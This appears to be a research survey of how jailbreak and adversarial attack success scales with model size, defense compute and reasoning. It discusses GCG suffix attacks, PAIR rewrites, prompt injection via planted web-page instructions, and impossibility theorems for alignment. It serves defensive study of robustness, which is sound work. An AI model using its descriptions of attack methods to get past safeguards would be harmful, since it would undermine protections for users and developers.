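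In the preliminary 2024 study, attack success leveled off at different values for different model sizes, which seemed to fit the sum better. The 2025 study trained for longer and brought attack success below 5% at every size, which removed much of that evidence. Telling the two formulas apart would require training small models until they stop improving.

Both formulas may still be too simple, because attack success could be the sum of several weaknesses that shrink at different rates with training. Canale proves that a sum of power laws with positive coefficients always curves upward on logarithmic axes, so a falling curve flattens as the slowest-shrinking weakness comes to account for most of the remaining attack success. Suppose that 39 percentage points of attack success fall with an exponent of −0.5 and one point falls with an exponent of −0.05 (again illustrative). A power law through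 the values at 1 and 100 units of compute would predict 0.06% at a million units, while the true value would be 0.54%. A floor is the extreme case, in which one exponent is zero.

Canale tested for this kind of curvature in the defense compute needed to reach 10% on Spam. The estimated curvature was upward, as the theorem predicts for a sum, but not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). If the curvature is real, extrapolating with the exponent of 0.60 will underestimate how much defense compute larger models need.

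### Attack success against model size

The relation between attack success and model size alone is too irregular to support any of the formulas. On Spam, attack success rose with size over part of the Pythia range, and the first four formulas can't change direction. The broken power law can, but with two breaks it has nine constants to fit to only ten Pythia sizes. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough breaks their formula fits almost any smooth curve, so a close fit here would be very weak evidence for it.

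Attack success also varies irregularly with model size in generative models, according to two papers from 2026. *JailBound* (2026) reports that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and 12-billion-parameter Gemma models were easier to attack than both the smaller and the larger models it tested in each family. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) describes an earlier test of models trained to imitate a larger DeepSeek model, in which GCG's success rate rose from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion.

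Some studies test too few models to detect even a strong trend. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that size did not significantly predict robustness across seven models. The rank correlation was a fairly strong −0.64, but with seven models it needed to be about 0.79 in either direction to be significant. The models also differed in architecture and training, so even a significant result would have been hard to attribute to size.

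The cleanest size comparison is in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), which tested twelve models at each of three sizes.

| Parameters | Lowest average success rate among the twelve | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 74.6% | 80.5% |
| 300 million | 63.5% | 77.5% |
| 1 billion | 46.2% | 51.9% |

The largest models were clearly harder to attack. But a researcher with only one model at each of the two smaller sizes could have seen attack success fall by 17 percentage points or rise by 3 between those sizes, depending on which models they tested.

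Even these data don't show which formula is better. A power law and a logit line through the midpoints of the first and last ranges predict 66% and 68% for the middle size, both inside the measured range. At 100 billion parameters, they predict 16% and 4%. Neither forecast is reliable enough to use, because the data span less than one order of magnitude in model size and the forecasts extend the trend over two more.

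Most formulas that researchers fitted to attacks on generative models in 2026 use variables other than model size and defense compute. *Escaping Alignment* uses attack effort. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) fits a sigmoid to features of the prompt, such as the number of harmful examples it contains. It tests the fit soundly, on combinations of features left out of the fitting, but the fit can't predict how attack success changes as the model grows.

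The closest thing to a fit against model size is a pilot by Canale on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Canale measured how much training it took to correct several kinds of bad answers to two-choice questions. The compute needed to correct risky stated dispositions, such as a wish for power, grew as the 0.48 power of model size, and the local exponent rose toward 1 among the largest models. The pilot did not measure resistance to jailbreaks, but it also suggests that an exponent fitted to small models may be too low for larger ones.

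### How the training recipe changes the curve

A curve fitted against defense compute applies to one way of using that compute. If a new search method found equally useful examples with a hundredth of the compute, the curve and the constant-success line would only shift. On a power law with an exponent of −0.3, attack success at any level of compute would fall to a quarter of what it was, but the exponent and any floor would stay the same. They could change only if the method found different examples.

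Continuous adversarial training, which is related to the activation-based methods that Howe and colleagues suggest, might do both. It follows the gradient directly to adjust the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, whereas GCG tests whole tokens. One step takes about as much compute as three forward passes, compared with 131 for a GCG iteration.

The adjusted vectors usually correspond to no real token, so it isn't obvious why this training should protect against attacks made of text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. For simplified transformers that solve regression problems, it proves an upper bound on the error under attack that gets smaller as training allows larger perturbations. This result doesn't predict the shape of the curve for a real chatbot.

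Examples that take little compute to generate can also be the wrong ones to train on. When Canale analyzed classifiers trained against random tokens, GCG's success rate did not fall to the 10% target at any model size, and its lowest values were between 15% and 35%. With GCG in the training loop, all 16 Spam runs reached the target. A formula with a constant term, fitted to the random-token results, might well give a high floor that better training examples would remove.

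The length of the attacks used in training matters too. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied attacks that add a string of tokens, or suffix, to the end of a request. Longer suffixes are more effective but take more memory and time to find. Fu and colleagues argue that robustness depends on the ratio

√(M_test) / M_train

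where M_test is the length of the attacker's suffix and M_train the length used in training. If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, the defender only has to double the training length.

The theoretical argument again uses a simplified transformer that solves regression problems. The part of its error bound that depends on suffix length is proportional to M_test²/M_train⁴, the fourth power of the ratio √M_test/M_train. The result assumes that the suffix isn't much longer than the prompt. It is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that the actual error follows the ratio.

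To test the idea, Fu and colleagues trained five chatbots of 7 to 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. For GCG, the correlation between attack success and the ratio was above 0.7 on every model. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced attack success by at least 30% in every experiment, even against 120-token suffixes. The correlation was less consistent for attacks the models had not trained against, in some cases because those attacks rarely succeeded.

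These results support training on short suffixes more strongly than they support the square root. Ratios with a somewhat different exponent would rise and fall with this one, so they would probably correlate with attack success as well. Shorter suffixes also reduced training time only modestly, from 20.4 hours with 50 tokens to 13.8 hours with 20 for Vicuna-7B.

Training on longer suffixes also gave little extra protection against PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request. PAIR's success rate against Vicuna-7B was 84% before adversarial training, 42% after training with 20-token suffixes, and 55% with 50-token suffixes. Plotting these rates against suffix length shows what looks like a floor, but it may only mean that training on suffixes does little to protect against rewritten requests.

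Howe and colleagues used ten-token GCG suffixes in both training and testing, so their curves can't show the effect of longer suffixes. If the square-root relation between training and attack suffix length holds for their classifiers, keeping the same robustness against 40-token suffixes would require training on suffixes of about 20 tokens.

Changing the recipe with model size may also have affected Canale's exponent. On the four smallest Pythia models, which all trained for 60 rounds, the exponent is 0.25 instead of 0.60, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. The interval is too wide to show whether the recipe caused the difference.

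### A procedure for choosing

Since the data rarely single out one formula, the aim should be to rule out the bad ones.

1. **Keep the recipe, the attack and the test cases fixed.** If the recipe has to change with model size, fit the models that share a recipe separately as well.
2. **Fit all the candidates to the counts of successes and failures.** The fitting method affects which part of the curve counts most. Caballero and colleagues minimize squared differences in log(y + 1). With attack success as a fraction, the difference between 1% and 2% then counts no more than the difference between 50% and 51.5%, so the fit nearly ignores the low rates that matter for a floor.
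3. **Plot the residuals, the differences between the measured and fitted values.** If the measurements are above a falling line at both ends and below it in the middle, the decline is slowing and a straight line is wrong. The slope alone can give the opposite impression from the curves, as in the Qwen2.5 fits on Harmless that Howe and colleagues warn about.
4. **Hold out the largest sizes and predict them.** *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of models that predict what a robot will see, fitted several formulas to 47 checkpoints of models with up to 2 billion parameters and scored them on 33 checkpoints at 4 and 8 billion. It is important to leave out whole sizes, because checkpoints of the same model resemble each other. To choose the number of breaks, Caballero and colleagues recommend a separate validation set made up of the largest points that remain in the fit.
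5. **Report every formula that survives, with its forecast.** *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that extrapolations remain uncertain even with formulas that have predicted well before. In the example with three measurements, the honest forecast for 100 million units is anywhere from 0.07% to 3.6%, and the developer can't yet say whether there is a floor.

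## Telling a slow decline from a nonzero floor in the data

Three measurements were too few to show whether attack success had a floor, and the problem remains even when there are only two candidate curves. Take these two, with illustrative constants, for attack success S against defense compute x:

- slow decline: S = 0.30·x^(−0.5)
- floor at 1%: S = 0.01 + 0.29·x^(−0.58)

| Defense compute x | Slow decline | Floor at 1% | Expected successes in 500 test cases |
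|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 150 and 150 |
| 10 | 9.5% | 8.6% | 47 and 43 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 15 and 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.5% | 5 and 8 |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.5 and 6 |

A researcher who stops at x = 100 sees the two curves differ only at x = 10, by four successes. Sampling error alone typically changes the count there by about six. At x = 10,000, the second curve is nearly four times as high as the first, and the gap keeps growing.

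The slope explains why the floor is so hard to see. For S = c + a·x^(−b), the slope on logarithmic axes is

−b·(1 − c/S)

A floor c becomes visible only once attack success S is within a few multiples of it. When S is 30 times the floor, the slope is within about 3% of −b, so the curve looks like a plain power law. When S is three times the floor, the slope is a third shallower than −b. In the example, the slope goes from −0.56 at x = 1 to −0.39 at x = 100, and a straight line with slope −0.5 fits well enough between those points.

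More test cases, lower success rates and a wider range of compute all help distinguish a slow decline from a nonzero floor, but not equally. The next table gives the approximate number of test cases needed at each point for an 80% chance of rejecting a plain power law at the 5% significance level, assuming the curve with the 1% floor is the true one.

| Values of x measured | Test cases needed at each point |
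|---|---|
| 1, 10, 100 | 16,000 |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 2,100 |
| 1, 10, 100, 10,000 | 650 |

Extending the range is far more effective than adding test cases, because the curves differ at low rates. But going from the first row to the last takes 100 times the defense compute, which may be infeasible for the larger models.

If more defense never makes attacks more successful, every measured attack success rate is an upper limit on the floor. But no finite set of measurements, even without error, can prove that the floor is above zero, because a slow enough decline toward zero could produce the same measurements.

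### Evidence that attack success keeps falling

With enough adversarial training, Howe and colleagues brought attack success below 5% at every model size. This rules out a floor much above 5% for these classifiers against GCG, the attack they trained on. It is only weak evidence against a floor of 1%. At a success rate of 5%, that floor would reduce the slope by only a fifth, which is hard to detect from 25 successes in 500 test cases.

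The result also holds only for a fixed attack strength. Running more iterations raises the success rate again, so a claim that attack success "goes to zero" must include a limit on the attacker's effort.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) provide a different kind of evidence in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They varied how much OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering each request, with no adversarial training for the tasks and no information about the attacks given to the models. The horizontal axis is therefore compute that the defender uses again for every request, rather than the defense compute of the earlier curves.

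Most of the tasks had one clearly right answer. In one set, the model had to solve arithmetic and competition mathematics problems and ignore a marked section of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the right answer or multiply the right answer by 7. In another set, the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions to output a particular word. The researchers also varied the attacker's effort, measured as the length of the attack text, the number of attempts or the number of planted instructions.

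On these tasks, attack success tended to zero as reasoning increased, for any fixed amount of attacker effort. It sometimes rose first, because with very little reasoning the model couldn't always carry out the attacker's instruction to multiply by 7. In those cases, a curve fitted only to the low end of the reasoning range would have sloped upward.

Zaremba and colleagues describe the trend from plots and don't fit a formula with a constant term. Their results are good evidence against a high floor on clear-cut tasks, but don't show whether the last fraction of a percent of attack success would disappear too. Zaremba and colleagues write that it is still open whether attack success tends to zero in all settings.

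### Where more reasoning did not help

The clearest exception was requests where it is unclear whether the model should comply. An automated attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of a set of harmful requests, and it usually succeeded within a few, however much the model reasoned. In a separate test with long attack prompts, the success rate stayed below 5% on the original requests but reached 25% on a reworded version, and more reasoning didn't seem to help there either.

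Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grader. The attacker often rewrote a request until its harmful intent was gone, and answering the new version may have been within OpenAI's policies. The grader still compared the answer with the original request and counted the attack as a success. For example, the model answered one reworded request about plagiarism with a general account of known methods, which the grader marked as a violation although nothing in it was illegal.

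If this explanation is right, more reasoning could never bring the measured rate to zero, because the model would be following its policy correctly. But the explanation is based on a reading of sample responses, and a developer has an obvious interest in it being true. A request with its intent removed may also still get the attacker something useful. To settle this, people who know the policy would need to judge the rewritten request, and others would need to judge how much the answer helps with the original goal.

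The results from human testers were less tidy. Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
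| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The rate in the bottom row could easily still be falling, even though it looks like a plateau near 20%. Each percentage comes from 80 prompts, and the 95% interval for the last one runs from about 12% to 29%. The row above suggests that the rate was still falling, since direct attacks took the most attempts at the highest level. The 20% also covers only prompts that had already worked at some other level, so it isn't an ordinary attack success rate.

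Reasoning can also fail on individual requests even when it helps on average. Some attacks made the model reason less than usual. In other cases it reasoned for unusually long without making progress. Except at the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of reasoning traces than in median-length traces. The curve therefore applies to the amount of reasoning the developer requests, but an attacker may be able to change how much the model does.

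Images were the other notable exception. On 200 images altered to mislead a different model, attack success against a version of o1 that accepts images fell only from 46% to 39%. Zaremba and colleagues describe this as a consistent improvement. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a plateau well above zero. The drop amounts to 14 images, so the data fit either description.

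McDonald and colleagues propose that extra reasoning helps only if the model can still make sense of the attacked input, which adversarial training makes more likely. They compared three related image-and-text models with different amounts of adversarial training. In one test, they repeated a defensive instruction in the prompt up to five times, a crude way to use more compute, and counted the steps a gradient-based attack needed. In another, they asked the models to classify the 200 images with and without written reasoning.

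| Adversarial training | Attack steps, no instruction → repeated five times | Attacked images classified correctly, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 → 7.4 | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| Light | 6.7 → 9.2 | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Heavy | 25.4 → 63.2 | 62.0% → 73.0% |

The attack steps support the hypothesis well. The classification results are weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a significant benefit for the two trained models and none for the untrained one, but the gains of the untrained and lightly trained models differ by only six images.

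A third test used a 20-billion-parameter model that can reason for thousands of tokens. More reasoning clearly improved its accuracy on the attacked images only after the researchers had adversarially trained the component that processes images. One result conflicts with the title's idea that robust models gain the most. Some training settings produced models that started with higher accuracy on attacked images but lower accuracy on ordinary ones, and these models gained less from reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already achieved most of the possible improvement.

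They also cite concurrent work by Wu and colleagues, which found that more reasoning can increase the risk when attackers can see the reasoning or when the model acts autonomously. Still, their own results show that a plateau along one axis can disappear when the defender changes something else, so a flat curve against reasoning compute doesn't establish that the remaining attacks are unavoidable.

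### Plateaus when the test attack differs from the training attack

The clearest plateaus in language models appear when researchers train against one attack and test with another. The first four rows of this table come from Howe and colleagues' experiments with Pythia classifiers on Spam. The last row also draws on Canale's reanalysis of their data on four tasks.

| Attack used in training | Attack used in testing | Result |
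|---|---|---|
| GCG, tokens at the end | The same with more iterations | Every size keeps improving |
| GCG, tokens at the end | BEAST, tokens at the end | Every size improves, with no apparent plateau |
| GCG, tokens at the end | GCG, tokens 90% of the way through | Large models keep most of their robustness; small ones improve slowly or level off |
| GCG, tokens at the end | GCG, tokens at the start | No size improves reliably |
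| Random tokens at the end | GCG, tokens at the end | No model reaches 10%; the lowest rates are 15% to 35% |

The second and last rows differ mainly in which attack is stronger. Robustness carried over from a strong attack to a weaker one, but only partly from a weak attack to a stronger one. More rounds of the weak attack did not make up for this, even with as many as 250 for the smallest models.

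Small models benefited more than large ones from training on random tokens. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models rely on simple cues, so seeing unexpected text at the end already helps them, while large models need harder examples. The 15% to 35% range isn't strictly a floor, since a rate that never reached 10% may still have been falling when training stopped. But the same architecture did much better on the same tasks when trained with GCG, so the model itself was not the limit.

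The position of the added tokens matters for a similar reason. A classifier can become robust to tokens at the end by learning to discount the end of the text, which doesn't help when the tokens are at the start. Larger models were more robust to a small change of position, but none was robust to the larger change. The attack that adds tokens at the start takes much more compute, so its result comes from a single training run per model size and would be worth repeating.

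These failures can create a floor in a mixed test. Suppose a share s of the attacks is of a kind that training doesn't affect, and these attacks succeed with probability q. Overall attack success is then

S = (1 − s)·a·x^(−b) + s·q

which levels off at s·q. If 5% of the attacks put their tokens at the start and 80% of those succeed, the floor is 4% (illustrative numbers). An attacker who discovers which kind works would use it every time, and the floor would then be 80%. The 4% depends on how the researchers put the test together.

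### The plateau predicted for image classifiers

The most detailed estimate of a floor comes from 2024 work on image classification, which is still the best example of fitting a floor and then investigating its cause.

Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained classifiers with 6 to 316 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes such as horse and truck. The attacker could change each pixel's value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Most of the training images came from image generators of varying quality, measured by a score called FID that is zero for a perfect generator. The fitted law for the loss under attack is

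L = A/N^0.24 + B′/D^0.23 + E′

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The last term is the floor, and it depends on image quality:

E′ = 0.48·(1 + FID)^0.16

Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to robust accuracy with a line fitted to their results, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496·L. With perfect training images and unlimited N and D, the loss falls to 0.48 and accuracy reaches 90%. With images from their best generator (FID 1.65), the loss falls only to 0.56 and accuracy levels off at about 84%. Perfect training images would therefore lower the floor on attack success from about 16% to 10%, so at least 6 or so percentage points of that floor come from the training data.

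A floor is much easier to detect with this fit than in the example with 3% and 1%, because the measurements are already close to the supposed floor. For the largest model and dataset, the formula gives a loss of about 0.73, of which 0.56 is the constant.

The floor depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a plain power law to the lowest loss at each level of compute. For images from one of the better generators, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is below the limit of 0.56 that the other formula gives for those images. They describe the results of their approaches as similar, which is true for choosing a model size but not for whether a limit exists. Converting loss to accuracy adds uncertainty, because a straight line would put accuracy above 100% at any loss below 0.34, so the relationship has to bend somewhere.

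To look for a cause, the researchers examined the errors of their best model, which classified 73.7% of the 10,000 attacked test images correctly. Three members of the research group and GPT-4 labeled the 2,629 images it got wrong. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labeled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. In some, the object had become unrecognizable. In others, the attack had made it look like a different class, so most of the people made the same mistake as the model.

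A perfect classifier would presumably fail on most of these 727 images, since the recorded label no longer matches the picture. They make up 7.3% of the test set, so they could account for about 7 of the 10 percentage points in the predicted floor.

Assuming people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted plateau. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the attack targeted the model, not the people, and a better model would face different attacked images. Accuracy rises to 96.5% when the invalid images are left out, but some rise was inevitable because which images count as invalid depends on what the same people got wrong. The direct finding that hundreds of the test images no longer fit their labels is more convincing than the match.

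A few months earlier, Debenedetti and colleagues had fitted a formula with no ceiling at all to the same kind of data:

accuracy = C·(training FLOPs)^0.01

Their best model had a robust accuracy of 60.1%. On this curve, raising that to 90% would take about 10¹⁷ times the compute, though the factor could be anywhere from 10¹² to 10³⁵ because the exponent is rounded to 0.01. In practice, a rise this slow is as discouraging as a plateau, but the two have different remedies if the plateau comes from invalid images.

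The slow rise depended on the training recipe. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% by using far more and better synthetic images, a gain that would have taken about 700 million times the compute on the earlier curve. Debenedetti and colleagues had already seen a sign of this when they tried to reproduce a published model that had scored 63.6% and got 59.9%. On their fitted curve, closing that gap with compute alone would take almost 400 times as much compute, but their experiments covered only about a hundredfold range.

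### Finding out where a floor comes from

A measured floor can come from wrong labels, judge errors, a mismatch between training and test attacks, or the model itself. Label and judge errors are hard to notice until real successes become rare, because before then they make up a small share of the recorded successes. If either kind of error causes 1% of failed attacks to be counted as successes, the measured success rate will level off near 1% even as the true rate approaches zero.

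| True attack success | Recorded attack success | Share of recorded successes that are errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30.7% | 2% |
| 3% | 4.0% | 24% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 91% |

An audit of an undefended model would find almost nothing wrong, so researchers have to repeat it at the robust end of the curve. They should examine the recorded successes there, because a random sample of all attacked texts, like the one Howe and colleagues checked by hand, can easily miss the problem. If the attack had changed the right answer in 1% of texts, a sample of 100 would have a 37% chance of containing no such case. Checking all 25 successes that remain at a 5% success rate would take less work and be more informative.

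Researchers can test for a mismatch by adding the missing attack to the training loop and checking whether the success rate starts falling again. The GCG-trained models already provide this comparison for random tokens, but nobody seems to have run the experiment on these classifiers for tokens at the start of the text. If training on both positions lowered both success rates, the earlier plateau would have been due to a gap in the training data. If one rate rose as the other fell, the model's capacity would be a more likely explanation.

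A floor is evidence about the model itself only if it survives all these checks. Some theorems on unavoidable vulnerability would predict such a floor. PasswordMatch, the task of comparing two passwords, would be a good place to look for one. Its instructions tell the classifier to ignore anything after the second password, so an attack can't change the right answer, and no judge is needed. A program generates the examples, so researchers could produce the 16,000 test cases that a narrow range of defense compute would require.

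## Theoretical arguments for and against a nonzero floor

Most of the theorems that seem to rule out a fully robust language model prove that a successful attack exists, or that an attacker who makes enough effort will find one. A nonzero floor is a stronger claim, because it has to hold at a fixed level of effort.

### Unlimited effort and fixed effort

Suppose that attack success S depends on attack effort A and defense compute D as

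S = 1 − exp(−A/D)

In the same formula, S tends to one as A grows with D fixed, and to zero as D grows with A fixed. A proof that unlimited attack effort always succeeds is therefore not evidence of a nonzero floor.

A more general version replaces D with Dᵏ, where k is the slope of the constant-success line. This table starts from an illustrative success rate of 10%.

| k | Only the defender spends 100 times as much | Both spend 100 times as much |
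|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 65% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.1% |

Only k = 0 gives a floor. With k between 0 and 1, as Howe and colleagues measured, attack success falls toward zero at fixed effort, but the attacker still gains an advantage when both sides increase their effort. Proving a floor requires showing that some fixed amount of attack effort succeeds at or above a fixed nonzero rate against every level of defense.

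### Prompts that are long enough

The best-known impossibility result for chatbots comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture:

P = α·P₋ + (1−α)·P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model sees a prompt. The components could correspond to different kinds of source in the training data. A prompt s changes the weights by Bayes' rule, so the odds of the ill-behaved component become

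[α/(1−α)] · [P₋(s)/P₊(s)]

The main assumption is that the components stay distinguishable, so that each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies these odds by at least e^β on average. However small α is, enough sentences will outweigh it. The theorem guarantees that a prompt of this many sentences exists:

(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

Here ε is how close the model's average behavior score, on a scale from −1 to 1, must come to the ill-behaved component's average score.

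The guaranteed length grows only logarithmically as the behavior becomes rarer, which is bad for the defender. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, it is 4.4 sentences for α = 10⁻⁸ and 8.1 for α = 10⁻¹⁶, so making the behavior a hundred million times rarer less than doubles the length. In an experiment on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot, Wolf and colleagues estimated that about three sentences would be enough, which was close to what they observed. They couldn't extract the ill-behaved component from the model, so they used a separately trained model as a stand-in.

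This still doesn't imply a floor at a fixed prompt length. There are finitely many prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, for instance, so the ratio P₋(s)/P₊(s) has a largest value among them if P₊ gives each one some probability. If training lowers α toward zero without changing the two components, the odds of the ill-behaved component fall toward zero for all of these prompts. For example, if each sentence multiplies the odds by e⁵, a ten-sentence prompt gives the ill-behaved component a weight of 98% when α is 10⁻²⁰, 34% at 10⁻²² and 0.5% at 10⁻²⁴.

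Wolf and colleagues write that limits on prompt length could protect a model "in theory", but a limit of a few sentences would make most chatbots useless. Training may also change the components. The estimated β was about five times larger for the finished chatbot than for the model before safety training, and they conjecture from this that training makes bad behavior rarer but easier to single out with a prompt. A floor would follow if no amount of training could push α below some minimum or keep the required prompt length growing, but the theorem takes α and β as given.

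An example in the same paper illustrates the two limits. If the developer generates n responses and a perfect selector picks the best one, the guaranteed prompt length rises by only ln(n)/β, or 1.4 sentences for 1,000 responses at β = 5. But if a fixed prompt produces bad behavior 99% of the time, all 1,000 responses would be bad only 0.004% of the time.

Wolf and colleagues overstate their result when they summarize it as applying to any behavior with a nonzero probability. A model that writes every sentence independently and makes 1% of them harmful is a counterexample, because no prompt can raise that rate. The theorem requires an ill-behaved component that stays harmful sentence after sentence, and this model gives long harmful texts far too little probability to contain one. Real chatbots respond to context, but the power law that Anil and colleagues found for prompts full of examples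 suggests that each additional example adds less than a constant β would imply.

### An attack that exists but may be out of reach

Other theorems on language models establish even less about effort. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that for almost all parameter settings, a standard transformer can produce any output from some input. Many of its layers compute f(normalized x) + x. Normalization bounds the first term, so for any desired output, some x makes up the difference.

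The inputs in this theorem are continuous vectors inside the model, which someone typing a prompt can't set freely. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that the result doesn't directly apply to prompts, and that such an input may be infeasible to find. They also made GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published years after the model was trained. The sentence's content must have come from them, so even a successful attack of this kind needn't reveal anything the attacker didn't know.

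*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that no single parameter setting can exactly meet one requirement on harmful inputs and a different one on benign inputs. The proof treats both requirements as analytic functions, which can be written as a power series around every point. If two such functions agree on any small open region, they must agree everywhere connected to it. However, analytic functions can approximate different targets arbitrarily closely on separate closed, bounded regions. The theorem therefore rules out meeting both requirements exactly, but it doesn't rule out an error rate that keeps falling toward zero.

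*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no set of guardrails is complete. But the exceptions to any given set could be extremely rare or hard to find, so incompleteness doesn't imply a nonzero floor.

### Overlap between classes

A true floor arises when an attack destroys the information that separates right answers from wrong ones. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculate this floor exactly for two equally common classes. If an attacker can turn an example of each class into the same input, every classifier must get at least one of the two wrong. If at most a share m of each class can be paired this way, using each example only once, the lowest possible error rate is m/2. In the theorem, 1 − m is the optimal transport cost, the smallest share of each class that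 can be left unpaired.

In an illustrative set of 100 spam and 100 legitimate emails, an attacker who can change a few words might be able to make six spam emails each identical to a different legitimate one. Any classifier would then make at least six errors in 200, or 3%, and a larger model or more adversarial training wouldn't lower that minimum. The theorem also holds for finite sets of examples, where it becomes a standard matching problem, so it applies to discrete text.

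The floor depends on what the attacker may change. In the main experiments by Howe and colleagues, the attacker adds ten tokens to the end of a text. Two different texts are still different after this, so m is zero unless the same text appears with both labels. The same is true if the attacker adds the ten tokens at the start. Overlap therefore can't explain why their classifiers stayed vulnerable to the suffix attack.

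Overlap matters more for chatbots, because an attacker can rewrite the whole request. A nurse and a poisoner could send the same question about a lethal dose, and a model given only the question has to treat them alike. If such pairs cover 4% of both harmful and legitimate requests, the rates of attack success and wrongful refusal must add up to at least 4%. The developer could accept 1% attack success and 3% wrongful refusals, or refuse all the ambiguous requests, which would bring attack success to zero and wrongful refusals to 4%. The theorem sets a floor only for the sum of the two rates, so a curve of attack success alone can fall below it.

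Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the bound for pairs of image classes, using 2,000 training images per class. When the attacker could change every pixel slightly, the classes were too well separated for the bound to be informative. This is the kind of attack behind the plateau predicted for image classifiers. When they limited the total change to the image instead, adversarially trained classifiers made more errors than the bound required, and the gap widened as the limit increased. As far as this sample can show, much of the vulnerability they measured was therefore a failure of training. However, a few thousand examples miss many near matches between the classes in the full population, so the calculated floor tends to be too low. This problem is probably worse for text, because a text can be reworded in so many ways.

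### Geometry in many dimensions

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends the transport approach using the geometry of high-dimensional data. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) makes a related argument that doesn't require the original classes to overlap. In a high-dimensional space, almost every point in a region that fills less than half the space is close to the region's edge, so small changes can push most points across it.

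Their version for attacks that change only some coordinates is the closest to editing tokens. Suppose an input has n coordinates between 0 and 1, and the classifier assigns a class at most half of the space. A random example from that class is either misclassified already or vulnerable to changes in at most t coordinates, with probability at least

1 − 2U·exp(−t²/n)

U is the highest density of the class divided by the density of data spread evenly over the whole space. For evenly spread data, U = 1, and changing 18 of 100 coordinates is enough to break at least 90% of examples.

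The inequality behind this result also holds for sequences of tokens, but the assumption that U is small doesn't hold for language. The bound is informative only if U is below about eⁿ/2. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, text would need more than 18,000 equally likely tokens at every position to meet that condition, and real text is far more predictable. With 20 equally likely options per position, a crude description of language, the formula gives 280 changes for a 100-token text, which is more than the number of tokens available to change, so the bound provides no floor.

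*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) starts from ordinary mistakes instead. In spaces with this geometry, even a classifier that gets only 1% of normal inputs wrong can't be robust, because most inputs are close to one of its mistakes. This argument depends on the same kind of spread-out data. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) restates the result of Shafahi and colleagues for a growing number of dimensions, again assuming that U stays bounded.

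Images don't clearly meet that condition either. Shafahi and colleagues show that enlarging pictures of handwritten digits adds dimensions without making robustness fundamentally harder, provided the allowed change grows in proportion. They also found classifiers of color photographs much easier to fool than classifiers of enlarged digits with about the same number of dimensions, and they attribute the difference at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves a converse, that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class puts much of its probability into a small part of the space. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) tested the geometric explanation on real image data and concluded that it can't be the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

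For language models, the geometric argument for a nonzero floor is much weaker than the argument from overlap. The geometric argument makes vulnerability inevitable only under an assumption that fails when data are predictable, although predictable data don't guarantee robustness.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

Many developers put a separate filter in front of a model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that such a filter can fail completely. Under a cryptographic assumption that some problems take a minimum amount of time to solve, they construct a model and a set of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones. Such a filter must let through about 99% of the harmful prompts if it lets through 99% of the harmless ones.

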